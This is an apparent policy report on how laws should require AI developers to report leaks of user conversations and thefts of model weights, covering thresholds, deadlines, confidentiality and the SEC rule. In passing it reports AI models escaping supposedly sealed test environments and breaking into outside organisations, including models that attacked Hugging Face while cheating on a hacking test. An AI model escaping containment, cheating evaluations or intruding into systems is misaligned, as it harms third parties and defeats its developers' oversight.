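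The threshold can also miss a model stolen during training. Suppose a thief copies the weights when the developer has used 8 × 10^25 operations of a planned 3 × 10^26. The company already counts as a frontier developer because it has begun to train a frontier model. But the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the developer could argue that the stolen file wasn't one yet, even though the thief could finish training it. The bill could close this gap by covering any saved version of a model that the developer intends to take past the threshold.

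Moran's bill would cover models based on what they can do. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and would then designate the models and developers above them. This would track risk more closely and could cover a small model that is unusually good at designing pathogens. It would also take the decision away from developers, who could have avoided reporting under New York's 2025 text by running poor tests.

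The weakness is that officials can't designate a model they haven't heard of, and a developer's newest model may be the one most worth stealing. Testing should also apply to the weights without any of the protections around them. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to rud.is (2026), a security blog, but Fable 5, the public version, runs with a wider set of classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests. A regulator that judged Fable 5 by its behaviour in public would underrate it, because a thief who took its weights would have Mythos 5.

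#### The comparison with public models

The EU Code uses a third measure for its security duties, though not for its reporting duties. Signatories must protect a model against theft unless it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense up to a point, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is freely available, and heavy security for the weaker one would be wasteful.

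The exemption grows as open-weight models improve. Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but outperformed some leading closed models in certain categories, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. For example, Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 did better than Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Each such advance may exempt more closed models from the Code's security duties, starting with developers' smaller and older ones.

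How many leaks the exemption covers depends on what "inferior" means. If a closed model is worse than Kimi K3 at coding but better at biology, a developer could call it inferior overall. The safer reading is that it must be inferior in every ability that matters to the risks in question, because a thief who wants help with a pathogen could still use its stronger biology ability.

The wording also applies regardless of how the public model became public. If a thief posted a stolen frontier model online, every weaker model in the industry would seem to become exempt, including the robbed developer's other weaker models. The Code also ends the security duties for a model once its own weights are available for download, which would apply to a leak like LLaMA's. That may be realistic, since a developer can't secure weights that anyone can download.

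A law on reporting shouldn't copy the exemption. Even if the stolen model is worse than a free one, the thief has found a way into the developer's storage, and the next model kept there may be the best in the world. The law could give developers longer to report the loss of an outdated model. The Code's commitment to report serious incidents rightly has no such exemption, though perhaps by accident. But a signatory that relies on the exemption needn't monitor the weaker model's weights closely, so it may not notice a theft that it is supposed to report.

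### The case against waiting for an injury

Under the injury condition in California, New York and Illinois, a report depends on investigators tracing an injury to the stolen model, which takes at least three discoveries. If there were three and each had an even chance of success, the state would learn of one such theft in eight. These odds are only illustrative, and the real ones may be lower for stolen weights.

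Developers currently find misuse by monitoring their own services. Anthropic's report on misuse describes detecting and disrupting operations by suspected state spies, extortion gangs and propagandists, all using Claude on Anthropic's systems. CBS News makes the same point about closed models generally, and adds that outsiders find it much harder to see how people use models that users run on their own hardware. Misuse of a stolen model is hard to detect for the same reason.

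The watermark in Miqu shows that a developer can sometimes recognise its own model, but Miqu was on a public website where anybody could examine it. Investigators of an attack would at best have some text or code that the model produced, and the attackers may have edited it.

The delay between theft and misuse matters because a developer can't recall the stolen copy, so a warning can prevent harm only during that time. A government that hears of the theft before the misuse begins could search for the copy, question the insider who took it, or tell other developers how the thief got in.

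Disclosing a leak could also alert defenders that they need to work faster. According to rud.is, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 a meaningful leap in hacking ability and held it back from general release while Project Glasswing, a joint effort with other organisations, worked to secure critical software. If somebody stole the weights, defenders would lose their head start and would need to know at once. Under the three state laws, Anthropic would not have to tell the state until someone was hurt.

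### The case for waiting

The legislators who added the injury condition have not explained it, but there are reasonable arguments for it.

One argument for a narrower definition of a reportable leak is that it produces fewer reports. This is persuasive for personal data, since the US health department receives tens of thousands of reports of small breaches a year. It is much weaker for weights, because only a small number of companies train frontier models. If 20 companies each reported five incidents a year, the government would receive about two reports a week. A duty triggered by access alone might produce more, which is a reason to exempt developers who can show that no weights left their systems.

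Whether an outsider copied a file is at least as clear a question as whether a poisoning months later resulted from the copy. Defining a reportable leak by copying would therefore give at least as much legal certainty as defining it by injury, even though a court can establish an injury more easily than an increase in risk.

Developers may also worry that a report of theft would be the main evidence against them in a lawsuit over their security. The FRONTIER Act does little to address this concern. Moran's bill would keep the report out of most proceedings against the developer, though the developer could still be held liable on evidence found in other ways. A law could adopt that protection without the bill's injury condition.

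The most serious objection is that a report might alert the thief. A thief who learns that the developer has noticed may move the copy, sell it quickly, or use it before anyone can prepare. Police may also want an insider to keep thinking nobody suspects him. These risks are a strong reason not to require a public announcement in the first days, but a weak reason to keep the government uninformed unless officials are likely to leak the report. A state emergency office may be less practised at keeping such secrets than an intelligence agency.

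A duty to report thefts whether or not they cause harm could also discourage developers from looking for them, because a company that discovers fewer thefts has fewer to report. Requiring injury reduces this incentive, but only by exempting most discoveries from the duty. Requiring developers to keep good records would address the problem more directly.

Many thefts are harmless, such as the theft of an old model that nobody would bother to misuse. A law can exclude these better by covering only dangerous models than by making injury a condition for reporting, because it can then reasonably assume that losing a covered model is serious.

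### How many thefts a developer would notice

Every design depends on the developer detecting the leak. In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a five-level scale for the security of model weights. A developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 is meant to withstand most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 is meant to withstand most of their top-priority operations.

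In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), this means the companies can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. The ratings come from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. They are consistent, though, with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, in which the company acknowledged gaps against sophisticated insiders and state hackers, according to Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Mehta also quotes Brianna Rosen, a former official, who says that neither company is fully at level 3.

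RAND's scale measures whether a developer can stop a theft, not whether it would notice one. The two are probably related, because attackers skilled enough to get past the defences are often skilled enough to avoid detection. Theft by insiders is also hard to detect. According to rud.is, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

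The public record shows a similar weakness. LLaMA and Miqu became known because the leakers posted the files, Anthropic learned of its contractors' access from an outsider, and Fireworks took about a month to establish that the intruders had reached weights. A foreign intelligence service would not publish its copy, so mandatory reports would reveal mostly accidents, careless partners and criminals, and miss many of the thefts that governments fear most. Officials shouldn't conclude from a year without reports that no weights were stolen.

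The EU Code asks signatories to keep a registry of every device that stores unreleased weights and to set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. It also suggests limiting how fast data can leave systems with access to the weights. At 100 megabits per second, the half-terabyte copy of a trillion-weight model would take about 11 hours to leave, so an attacker could finish overnight. At one megabit per second, it would take about 46 days, which gives the developer a fair chance of noticing. A determined attacker would look for a way around the limit, and an employee might carry a drive out of the building.

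Governments may sometimes learn of a leak before the developer does. Experts who spoke to the Financial Times called for closer cooperation with US agencies, which have classified intelligence about foreign capabilities. If an agency learns that a foreign laboratory is running a stolen model, the developer needs to know, but none of the reporting duties considered here requires the agency to tell it.

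The three definitions require a similar degree of certainty, and none requires proof. Moran's bill applies when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, the FRONTIER Act requires facts that establish a reasonable belief, and the Code includes cases that a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood". Not requiring proof is sensible because a developer that waited for it might wait as long as Fireworks did, or longer.

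Standards that depend on having reason to believe the weights were copied are less helpful when the evidence is missing. A developer that has deleted its traffic records could honestly say it has no reason to believe anyone copied the weights, whereas a presumption like HIPAA's would require it to report. The government would receive some false alarms, but a false alarm about weights does little harm because the developer doesn't have to alarm millions of customers with a notice.

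## When the deadline starts, who is told and what stays confidential

Once a company knows it must report a leak, it has to work out when the report is due and who should receive it. When the deadline starts often matters more than how long it is.

### Four possible starting points

A deadline can start when the leak happens, or when the company discovers it, has reason to believe it happened, or formally decides that it did.

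Suppose an intruder copies 2,000 users' conversation logs from an AI company on 1 March 2027. On 8 March an automatic alert flags a large download, and an engineer makes a note to look into it later. On 15 March an analyst traces the download to the server that stores the logs and concludes that somebody probably took them. The company hires investigators, and on 5 April its lawyers read the findings and decide that a breach occurred.

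| Starting point | Date | 72-hour limit ends | 30-day limit ends | 60-day limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leak | 1 March | 4 March | 31 March | 30 April |
| Discovery, if the alert counts | 8 March | 11 March | 7 April | 7 May |
| Reasonable belief | 15 March | 18 March | 14 April | 14 May |
| Formal determination | 5 April | 8 April | 5 May | 4 June |

If the 72 hours ran from the lawyers' decision, the company would have until 8 April, a day later than under a 30-day limit running from the alert.

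None of the main laws starts the deadline at the leak itself, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic checked its past tests and found that Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The earliest case dated from April, so a 72-hour limit that ran from the event would have expired months before the company looked.

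California's breach statute, HIPAA and SB 53 all start the deadline at discovery, but only HIPAA defines discovery in detail. Under HIPAA, a hospital discovers a breach on the first day that any member of staff, other than the culprit, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If the AI company in the example were a hospital, it would probably have to count from 8 March, since a diligent engineer would have followed up the alert. California's breach statute doesn't define discovery, so the company could argue that its deadline runs from 15 March.

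Under the GDPR, the 72-hour deadline starts when the company becomes "aware" of the breach. The EDPB takes this to mean reasonable certainty that an incident has compromised personal data, and it allows a short investigation first. Under the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law, the test is similarly whether the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief. By this standard, the three weeks the company spent waiting for its investigators would not postpone the deadline, because the analyst already had the facts on 15 March.

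Colorado's 30-day deadline starts at the determination that a breach occurred, which the state defines as the point when there is enough evidence to conclude that one took place. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off a meeting to decide whether there was a breach, but it can still put off looking for evidence.

Another problem for large developers is that one team may know something the rest of the company doesn't. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the models had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team had noticed. The Hugging Face intrusion had not happened yet, but the FRONTIER Act would make "loss of control" of a frontier model reportable in itself. If the Act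 had been in force, if the escape counted as loss of control, and if the team's knowledge counted as OpenAI's, a report would have been due on 29 May, six weeks before the attack.

The bill does not specify whose knowledge starts the deadline. HIPAA's wording would settle this by counting what any employee knew or should have known. It would also fit developers that produce more test data than their staff can read.

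### Deadlines in the data laws

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline applies only to notifying the regulator. A company that has to tell the people affected must do so "without undue delay", with no fixed number of days. HIPAA gives a hospital up to 60 days from discovery to write to patients, but this is an outer limit, so a hospital with its letters ready on day 20 is not allowed to hold them until day 59.

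States have been moving to a 30-day deadline. New York adopted one in December 2024, and California's took effect on 1 January 2026. Colorado, Florida and Washington already had one. Florida allows 15 more days if the company gives the state a good reason in writing. Texas allows 60 days for notice to residents.

California and New York both give companies 30 days to notify users of a breach, but California allows more time when a company needs it to determine the scope of the breach. New York removed that exception when it adopted its limit and now allows delay only for the needs of law enforcement. After a leak of conversation logs, a company may have to search the logs before it knows which users to notify. That search might justify a late notice in California, but in New York the company would have to finish it within 30 days or notify everyone who might qualify.

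The starting point changes again when a vendor leaks the data. Under the GDPR, generally, as under California's law, the customer's deadline runs from the day the vendor tells it about the leak. Notion, for example, could have argued over whether Fireworks AI had really told it on 2, 6 or 8 November. Under HIPAA, if the vendor is legally the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days start when the vendor discovers the breach, so most of that time can pass before the hospital hears about it.

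**Staged reports.** Short deadlines work only if the company may send an incomplete report. The GDPR lets a company give the regulator information in phases, and a company that misses the 72-hour deadline must explain why. HIPAA lets a hospital write to patients more than once as it learns more. Under California's SB 53, reproduced on CounselStack, a developer that discovers more after its first report "may" amend it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require follow-up reports whenever the developer has material new information. If a developer reported the theft of one model and later found that the thief had taken two, it would have to report the second under that bill, but apparently not under SB 53.

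Police may ask a company to delay notice so that a thief doesn't learn the theft has been discovered. Under HIPAA, an official's oral request can delay notice for up to 30 days, and a written request can delay it for a longer period that the request specifies. California lets the company wait, with no maximum, until the police decide that notice will no longer compromise the investigation. The GDPR does not expressly provide for delaying the report to the regulator, but the EDPB accepts that a company may delay notifying individuals on police advice.

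When the police ask a company to delay telling users about a leak, the users bear the risk. If a user pasted her bank password into a leaked chat, the thief can keep using it while she doesn't know to change it. The company can quietly cancel its own access keys during the delay, but it can't change her bank password.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to co-founder Thomas Wolf, quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether the agent had reached customers' data and did not know which model was behind the attack. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and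 review recent account activity, and it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. They had been trying to cheat on a hacking test by stealing the answers from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But Reuters' sources said OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post, found clues in its logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and first spoke to Hugging Face on or around 20 July. OpenAI said the Reuters report had "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them.

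Both companies published before they had finished investigating, and OpenAI added details later. Its first post withheld the name of the software through which the models had escaped, while the vendor worked on a fix. An update on 28 July named the software, Artifactory, and disclosed that during the incident the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of such services directly. In August it published a fuller report, which included the warning signs from May.

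Hugging Face's notice was useful even though it left the main questions open. Users could replace a token on 16 July without knowing who had attacked the company. The notice may also have led OpenAI to search its logs, though Reuters could not establish what prompted the search. If Hugging Face had sent only a confidential report to a government office, OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise that its own models were responsible.

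The case also exposes a gap in who must disclose. Breach-notice laws bind the organisation that held the data, Hugging Face, but not the company whose software broke in. SB 53 would require a report of a loss of control only if it had caused death or injury. Under US law, then, OpenAI's public statement was probably voluntary. The company also told law enforcement and other authorities, a spokesperson said in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI AI Hacked Hugging Face In Hours, Attack Could've Taken Humans Weeks*, but Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI contacted it.

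### Who can act on the news

Users who learn that their chats have leaked can change their passwords, prepare for blackmail, and delete the chats still in their accounts so that another leak would expose less. They can also warn people the company has no way to reach, but only if the notice identifies which chats leaked. For example, a landlord who pasted in a tenant's letter knows where the tenant lives. A lawyer who pasted in a client's statement, or a therapist who pasted in session notes, may have a professional duty to tell the client, and can't fulfil it without hearing from the company first.

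An ordinary person can do very little after learning that model weights were stolen, but a government can warn other developers and take further action. Investigators can ask a court to make a cloud company preserve or hand over a rented server, and ask another country's police to seize one abroad. Intelligence agencies can look for signs that a foreign laboratory is running the model. Officials can tell power companies and hospitals to fix certain flaws at once, without saying why the fixes have become urgent.

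The public can help only when somebody has already posted the weights online, as with LLaMA and Miqu. Volunteers will then find and identify the files quickly, and keeping the theft secret protects nobody.

OpenAI decided for itself who to tell about an intrusion in 2023. A hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed their work and took details of how the company designed its technology, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but not the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024). They also didn't tell law enforcement, because they didn't believe the hacker had links to a foreign government, as Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After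 Internal Forum Was Hacked*. Both articles rely on The New York Times, which broke the story in July 2024, about fifteen months after executives told employees.

The company's reason for not telling the public follows data laws, under which a leak matters if it exposes people's information. By that standard the decision was defensible, since no customer information was exposed. Its reason for not telling the police is weaker. An AI company is poorly equipped to judge whether a hacker works for a foreign state, and the FBI can compare the intrusion with others the company does not know about.

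Most of the newer rules would still allow a developer not to disclose a leak like this. The state frontier laws cover weights and certain kinds of harm, not design secrets. Leaked forum posts about a model's design probably wouldn't meet the AI Incident Reporting Act's test either, since nobody could run the model from them.

### What the government must keep to itself

The rules differ in how far a report travels after the company sends it.

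| Rule | First recipient | Who else may receive it | What the public may learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's breach statute | Affected residents | The attorney general, above 500 residents | The sample notice |
| HIPAA | Patients | The health department, and the press for large breaches | An entry on the department's list, from 500 patients |
| GDPR | The regulator | The people affected, if the risk is high | Usually nothing |
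| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | Anonymised annual totals |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | State attorneys general who ask | Anonymised annual totals |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | The Secretary of Commerce | Other agencies, including police and intelligence, and ten leaders in Congress | Nothing by default |

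SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain one through a records request. The emergency office or the attorney general may pass a report on, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The law doesn't list other developers as permitted recipients. If a thief used a new method against one company, the state could tell the federal government, which could then warn the others.

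From 1 January 2027, the office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. Annual totals work well for hospital breaches but poorly for incidents at a handful of frontier developers. If the office reviews only one incident in a year, either readers can guess the company or the report has to be so vague that they learn almost nothing from it.

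The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act limits access to incident reports to officials with a "specific need to know" and provides for similar annual totals from 2028. Its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal records law, covers outside reviewers' assessments of very large developers but not incident reports. The Commerce Department could probably still refuse a request for incident reports under the general exemption for confidential business information, but a developer deciding how much to write about an unrepaired flaw would prefer a guaranteed exemption.

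The AI Incident Reporting Act gives that guarantee, according to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives. It exempts reports from federal, state and local disclosure laws, and submitting one does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege. But the bill also creates more places from which a report could leak, because the Secretary must inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Thefts that pose such a risk would most need secrecy, though perhaps Congress also most needs to hear about them.

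Confidentiality can keep customers, and the voters who live with the risk, from ever learning that a developer lost its weights twice in three years. A law could reduce this problem by requiring the developer's name to be published after a year or two, unless an agency certifies that doing so would still be dangerous.

### Whether a report should count against the developer

The AI Incident Reporting Act would limit how reports can be used, as well as keeping them confidential. Nobody could use a developer's report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against that developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Governments also could not use the information submitted "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer.

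The bill makes three exceptions. Agencies may use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. They may also use it to enforce the reporting duty, with penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation. And anyone can still use information obtained independently of the report to hold the developer liable.

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act has such a bar for incident reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, a report of a critical safety incident could lead the Under Secretary to require a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment. It could also lead to an emergency order suspending the developer's own use or development of a model, if the Secretary of Commerce found that this posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer and its associates, but it would not stop a thief abroad from running the stolen copy.

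#### The case for immunity

A useful report names the flaw, the safeguard that failed and the likely culprit, which plaintiffs could use in a lawsuit against the developer. Unless the law prevents that, the developer's lawyers will cut the report to the legal minimum. Under SB 53, that minimum is only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of the incident and whether it involved internal use of a model.

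Early reports also contain guesses. Fireworks AI's first bulletin, for example, was wrong. A developer that must report within days should be able to write down its best guess without having to defend it in court years later. Congress accepted this reasoning in 2022, when it included a similar protection in the law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks.

Supporters can also argue that an injured person loses little, because the bar covers only the report and material the developer wrote solely for it. Server records, emails and engineers' testimony remain available.

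#### The case against it

Secrecy and immunity together are harder on an injured person than either would be alone. She can use independent evidence of the theft only if she knows to look for it, and the report of the theft is secret. Suppose criminals use a stolen model to shut down a clinic, and a patient dies. The patient's family has a right to sue the developer over its poor security, but may never learn that anyone stole the weights.

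The bar on regulators is also hard to justify by the need for candour alone. If the Commerce Department read in a report that a developer protected its weights with a shared password, it should be able to make the developer stop. The exception for preventing risks to public safety might allow that. But the developer could argue that ordering it to change its security practices is regulation, which the bill forbids, and a court would have to decide.

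Opponents can also argue that the report is compulsory, and that a company facing a fine of $2 million a day shouldn't need a reward for obeying the law. This argument is less persuasive for stolen weights, because a fine deters silence only if somebody might discover the theft, and often nobody outside the company would.

The argument for keeping reports out of private lawsuits seems stronger than the argument for keeping them from regulators. A narrower bill could still bar the use of reports in private lawsuits, but let a regulator order repairs based on a report and require the government to tell a victim's family when investigators have traced the harm to a stolen model.

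### The securities rule

A developer whose shares trade on a US exchange must also report material cybersecurity incidents, and these reports are public from the start. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule, SEC (2023), requires the disclosure under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between regular reports. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must file within four business days after it determines that the incident is material. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, the filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its impact, or likely impact, on the company.

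The rule already applied to Google's parent and Meta, and now also applies to Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing for a possible listing when its models broke into Hugging Face, but the rule would not apply to the company before it listed.

The rule does not distinguish between kinds of information, so it covers model weights as well as customer data. It also covers systems that a company uses but does not own, such as a cloud provider's servers. A leak of 400 users' chats would rarely matter to investors in a very large company, but the theft of its newest model probably would, because a rival could run the copy and customers might doubt the company's security.

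Suppose a listed developer discovers such a theft on Monday 1 February 2027 and decides on Wednesday that it is material. It must file by Tuesday 9 February. SB 53 would not yet require a report, so California officials would learn of the theft from news reports that the thief could also read.

That order is backwards for weights, where the government should hear first and the public later, if at all. The rule does let the company leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and file first and amend later. The US Attorney General can also delay the filing for 30 days, and then extend the delay, by finding that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A request from local police isn't enough. To get a delay, the developer would need to reach the Justice Department within days, which gives it a reason to report to the federal government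 even though no frontier AI law yet requires it to.

The four days start only when the company decides that the incident is material, so the company controls the timing. To limit this, the SEC requires the decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. Still, a developer that has lost a copy of its weights and sees no misuse could spend weeks debating whether the loss matters to investors.

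Criminals have also tried to exploit the rule. In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack, although the rule's reporting duty had not yet taken effect. Someone who stole model weights could similarly threaten to report the developer to the SEC unless it paid a ransom.

The SEC may rescind the rule. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) attributes the uncertainty to Paul Atkins becoming SEC chair in April 2025, a new Republican-appointed majority and continuing efforts to rescind the rules. The SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* lists responses from manufacturers, a bank and consumer groups to a 2025 petition against Item 1.05. On 10 April 2026 five banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind the item, according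 to Gharia's *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026). Their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), also asks the SEC to drop the similar requirement for foreign companies listed in the United States, which report on another form.

Repealing the stock-market filing rule would remove the risk that a filing tips off a thief, but it would also end the only US requirement that now clearly makes a developer disclose a theft of weights before anyone has been hurt. The rule covers only listed companies and is meant to inform investors.

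## Six test leaks judged under each design

The triggers and recipients described so far are easiest to compare when applied to the same facts. The six leaks here are invented, though the leak of nameless transcripts resembles Notion's and the open log store resembles 302.ai's.

- Mental-health chats: an outsider copies 300 conversations about depression, self-harm and medication, each stored under the user's full name.
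- Nameless transcripts: an outsider copies two million conversations that carry no account names. Some users had pasted in working passwords.
- Open log store: a company leaves 5,000 users' conversations on a public server for 30 days and has no record of who visited it.
- Copied frontier weights: an unknown party copies the weights of a developer's newest model. Nobody has seen the copy in use.
- Failed theft: the same developer stops a skilled intruder just before they reach those weights.
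- Weaker weights: a thief copies a model that performs worse than several models anyone can download.

In these tests, every design covers both conversation logs and model weights, though few real laws do. The headcount rule requires notice when a leak affects 500 or more people, and the harm test requires it when the company judges that serious harm is likely. The presumption of breach follows HIPAA's. The duty with no harm test follows California's, which applies when there is reason to believe that an outsider acquired the information. Real laws seldom use a headcount as the sole trigger, so testing it that way exaggerates its faults.

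The last two columns of the table each use different triggers for different recipients. One follows the structure of the GDPR, in which the company notifies the regulator under a presumption and users under a harm test. In the other, the company notifies users under a presumption, and confidentially notifies a national authority whenever someone takes weights or has a credible chance of taking them.

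| Leak | Headcount of 500 | Harm test judged by the company | Presumption of breach | Harm-free duty | Regulator on a presumption, users on a harm test | Users on a presumption, national authority for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-health chats | No | If the company rates the harm as serious | Yes | Yes | Regulator, and users if the risk is high | Users |
| Nameless transcripts | Yes | If the company finds the passwords | Yes | Yes | Regulator, and users if the company finds the passwords | Users |
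| Open log store | If exposure alone counts | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Regulator | Users |
| Copied frontier weights | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Regulator | National authority |
| Failed theft | No | No | No | No | Nobody | National authority |
| Weaker weights | No | No | Yes | Yes | Regulator | National authority |

### Where the designs disagree

The headcount rule exempts the leak of mental-health chats because it affected 300 people, fewer than the threshold of 500. If the outsider had also copied 200 other people's recipe requests, the company would have to tell all 500 users, although the first 300 would be no worse off. The harm test should cover the chats, unless the company counts only financial harm or considers only the harm to a typical patient.

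For the nameless transcripts, the result under a harm test depends on how many the company reads. Suppose one transcript in a hundred contains a password. A company that reads 50 has a 60 per cent chance of finding none, and could honestly record that the files look harmless. Under a presumption, a sample of 50 would not be enough to show that the risk is low. Under either rule, the company still has to work out whom to notify. Notion could match its nameless chats to workspaces, but a company that can't would have to make a general announcement.

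Only the presumption clearly requires the company to notify users about the open log store. The company has no evidence that anyone took the conversations, so under the harm-free duty it can say it has no reason to believe that anyone did. A broader harm-free duty such as India's, which counts accidental disclosure, would probably cover this leak. The outcome under the headcount rule depends on whether "affected" means the 5,000 people whose chats were publicly accessible or the unknown number whose chats somebody opened.

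The headcount is zero for both the copied frontier weights and the weaker weights. Under a harm test, the developer has no evidence of misuse in either case, and for the weaker model it has a good argument that the thief gained little. The presumption requires the developer to report both leaks, because it can't show that its weights are uncompromised when it knows someone else has them.

None of the four simple designs covers the failed theft, since nothing left the developer's systems. A legislator who wants developers to disclose attempts has to list them separately.

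The combinations correct some of these faults and add others. Under the GDPR's structure, the regulator would hear of the mental-health chats even if the company underestimated the risk. But reports of stolen weights would go to a data protection authority, which can do little to find the weights. The other combination sends those reports to officials who can act, but no official would receive reports of conversation leaks, so nobody would check a company that wrongly decided it had rebutted the presumption.

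### A cost rule for notices to users

Extra notices make a design better only if they do some good. A notice to a user is worth sending when p × L × m is greater than c, where p is the chance that somebody misuses her data, L is what she would lose, m is the share of that loss that the notice prevents, and c is the cost of one notice.

The figures that follow are illustrative. With p = 0.02 and m = 0.25, a notice is worth $1 if the loss is $200 and $25 if the loss is $5,000. An email costs almost nothing to send, but if the user takes five minutes to read and act on it, and her time is worth $24 an hour, c is $2. The notice is then worth half its cost for the $200 loss and more than twelve times its cost for the $5,000 loss.

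The hardest value to defend is m. A value of 0.25 is close to the 21 per cent reduction in losses that Javelin estimated for identity-theft victims who find out within a week. But many people ignore breach letters, and if only one recipient in five acts, the average across recipients falls to 0.05. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites work by Kesari, who found that mandatory reports to state attorneys general cut identity-theft complaints by 10.1 per cent. That figure measures complaints, not losses, but it gives a plausible middle value.

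| Assumptions | Value of a notice if the loss is $200 | Value of a notice if the loss is $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02, m = 0.25 | $1.00 | $25.00 |
| Misuse is five times as common (p = 0.10) | $5.00 | $125.00 |
| Misuse is ten times rarer (p = 0.002) | $0.10 | $2.50 |
| Notice prevents less (m = 0.10) | $0.40 | $10.00 |
| Few people act (m = 0.05) | $0.20 | $5.00 |
| Misuse is rarer and few people act (p = 0.002, m = 0.05) | $0.02 | $0.50 |

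If notice costs $2, notifying someone of a $5,000 loss is worth the cost in every row but the last. Notifying someone of a $200 loss is worth it only when misuse is common. So notifying people about leaks of very private conversations is still worthwhile under any one of these pessimistic changes, but not when misuse is rare and most people are indifferent.

The rule leaves out the number of people affected because that number multiplies the benefits and the costs equally. If a notice is worth sending to each of 501 patients, it is worth sending to each of 300. A headcount threshold makes sense only for a cost that doesn't grow with the size of the leak, such as the time an official spends reading one report.

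L should be the average loss, which a few terrible cases can dominate. Suppose that three of the 300 people in the mental-health chats would suffer harm they value at $500,000 each, perhaps because a violent partner reads the file, and that the others would lose $200 each. The average loss is then about $5,200. A company that considers only the typical patient would use $200, which is too low by a factor of 26, and wrongly conclude that notice isn't worth its cost.

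A notice can also cause harm if somebody else in the household opens it. If one notice in a thousand did $5,000 of damage, c would rise by $5, to $7. The benefit of notice would still exceed its cost at the starting figures, but not if misuse were ten times rarer or if few people acted on the notice. Neutral wording would remove most of the added cost, so it matters nearly as much as the decision to send the notice.

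The result is different for the transcripts without names. For simplicity, suppose each of the two million transcripts belongs to a different person. One in a hundred contains a password whose misuse would cost $5,000, and misuse of any other transcript would cost $20. Notifying everyone would prevent about $700,000 of losses but take up $4 million worth of people's time. Notifying only the 20,000 people who pasted in passwords would prevent $500,000 of losses and cost $40,000, plus the cost of finding them. Targeted notice would still be worthwhile if the search cost $400,000, or if it found only half of the passwords and cost less than about $230,000.

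Searching takes time as well as money. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach of 24 October involved tens of thousands of files, some of which held customer data. Fireworks took until 8 November to confirm to Notion which data the attackers had accessed. In the meantime, a company could warn everyone with a one-line notice in their accounts. If the notice takes ten seconds to read, it costs each user about 7 cents of their time, and the average benefit is up to 35 cents.

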